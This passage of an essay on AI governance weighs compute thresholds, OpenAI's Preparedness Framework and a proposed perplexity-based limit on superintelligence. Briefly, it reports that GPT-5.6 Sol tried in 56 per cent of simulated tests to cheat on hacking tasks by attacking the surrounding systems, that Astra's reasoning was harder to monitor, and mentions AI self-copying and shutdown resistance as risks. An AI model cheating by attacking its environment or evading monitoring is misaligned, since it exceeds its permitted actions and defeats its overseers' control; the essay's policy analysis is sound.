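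But the count measures what went into the model, not what came out. Researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, the operations needed after $t$ months to match a model that once took $10^{25}$ would be

$$10^{25} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

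After four years this comes to about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$, 1/64 of the original figure. A model that would have been among the most advanced when the rule was written could then be far below the threshold.

Meanwhile, developers have been using more compute to train their models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over $10^{25}$ operations. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional, while missing efficient models that can do what the exceptional ones used to do. The Commission can raise the threshold to exclude more of the unexceptional models, but it would then miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering the threshold would have the opposite effect.

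Training compute also doesn't measure how much computing power people use when they run a model. Astra's attack on the browser took more than a day and many subagents. The same model, with the same training compute, would be less dangerous in the hands of someone who could run it for only a few minutes.

### Companies as their own examiners

A capability threshold avoids this problem because it depends on tests of the finished model, but the developer usually does most of the testing. OpenAI defined the Critical level, decided that Astra had reached it and judged the safeguards sufficient, and it can also rewrite the rules.

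OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. In the second case, the framework requires OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and conclude from its own assessment that the overall risk has not meaningfully increased.

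The same document predicted that OpenAI would update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI used the 2025 wording to classify Astra, its first model to reach Critical. The company had anticipated models at that level for years but had not finished revising its rules for them.

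To its credit, OpenAI gave its own flagship product the most restrictive classification available and delayed parts of its development and release. Calling a model too dangerous to release in full also advertises its power, but a company interested only in selling Astra could have read "many hardened systems" strictly and pointed to Irregular's results.

The law now limits this freedom slightly. California requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes and to explain any important change publicly within 30 days, but the developer can still lower its own standards without asking permission. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

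### What a list of dangers leaves out

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Mass unemployment could easily cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it would probably fail the last criterion because it would build up over years and governments could respond with benefits or retraining. A system that could replace most office workers but was useless at hacking, biology and AI research would cross none of OpenAI's thresholds, although it might well count as AGI under the company's Charter.

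Loss of control is also hard to fit into the list. OpenAI does track AI self-improvement, partly because very fast progress could leave people unable to oversee a system. But in its 2025 framework, the company puts an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to undermine its own safeguards, in a separate group of research topics, on the grounds that the threat models are not mature enough. This is understandable, since a threshold nobody can measure is not much use, but it leaves some of the least understood dangers with the weakest triggers. The EU's code of practice does list loss of control, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, though developers still have to find a way to test for it.

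A model's danger also depends on how it behaves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56 per cent of tests (OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48). Astra, which is more capable and ranks as more dangerous on the cyber scale, never did. OpenAI cautions that a lack of failures in tests doesn't prove a model is reliable, and it found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

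OpenAI has since put more weight on behaviour. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new requirements for evidence of alignment during training and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. It gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### A general limit without the word AGI

The best argument for keeping some general threshold is that a broadly capable system could cause harm in ways nobody has thought to list. By late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were making a similar proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and could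 raise the limits as safety techniques improved.

To measure progress towards such limits, they suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With the natural logarithm used here, a model that gave the correct token a probability of one half every time would score 0.69.

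The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports Pachocki's figures from tests on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a later model began solving open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that he doesn't know what they will be. This uncertainty is a reason to set a general limit, because nobody can write a specific threshold for an ability they haven't foreseen.

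Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in training efficiency. But Pachocki acknowledges that companies' scores aren't directly comparable because they use different test data, and that letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable without changing its perplexity. The score also has no obvious human equivalent. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* quotes Altman as wanting limits on "how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", but a loss of 0.76 doesn't show how a model compares with people at anything except predicting the test text.

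A general threshold, whether based on perplexity or on human performance, also gives a developer little guidance on what to do once a model crosses it. When Astra reached the Critical cyber level, OpenAI could withhold the ability to write attacks and sell the rest of the model. A finding only that Astra was an AGI would not have identified a particular ability to withhold. It could still justify a wider investigation, including into risks to jobs and human control that the existing lists miss.
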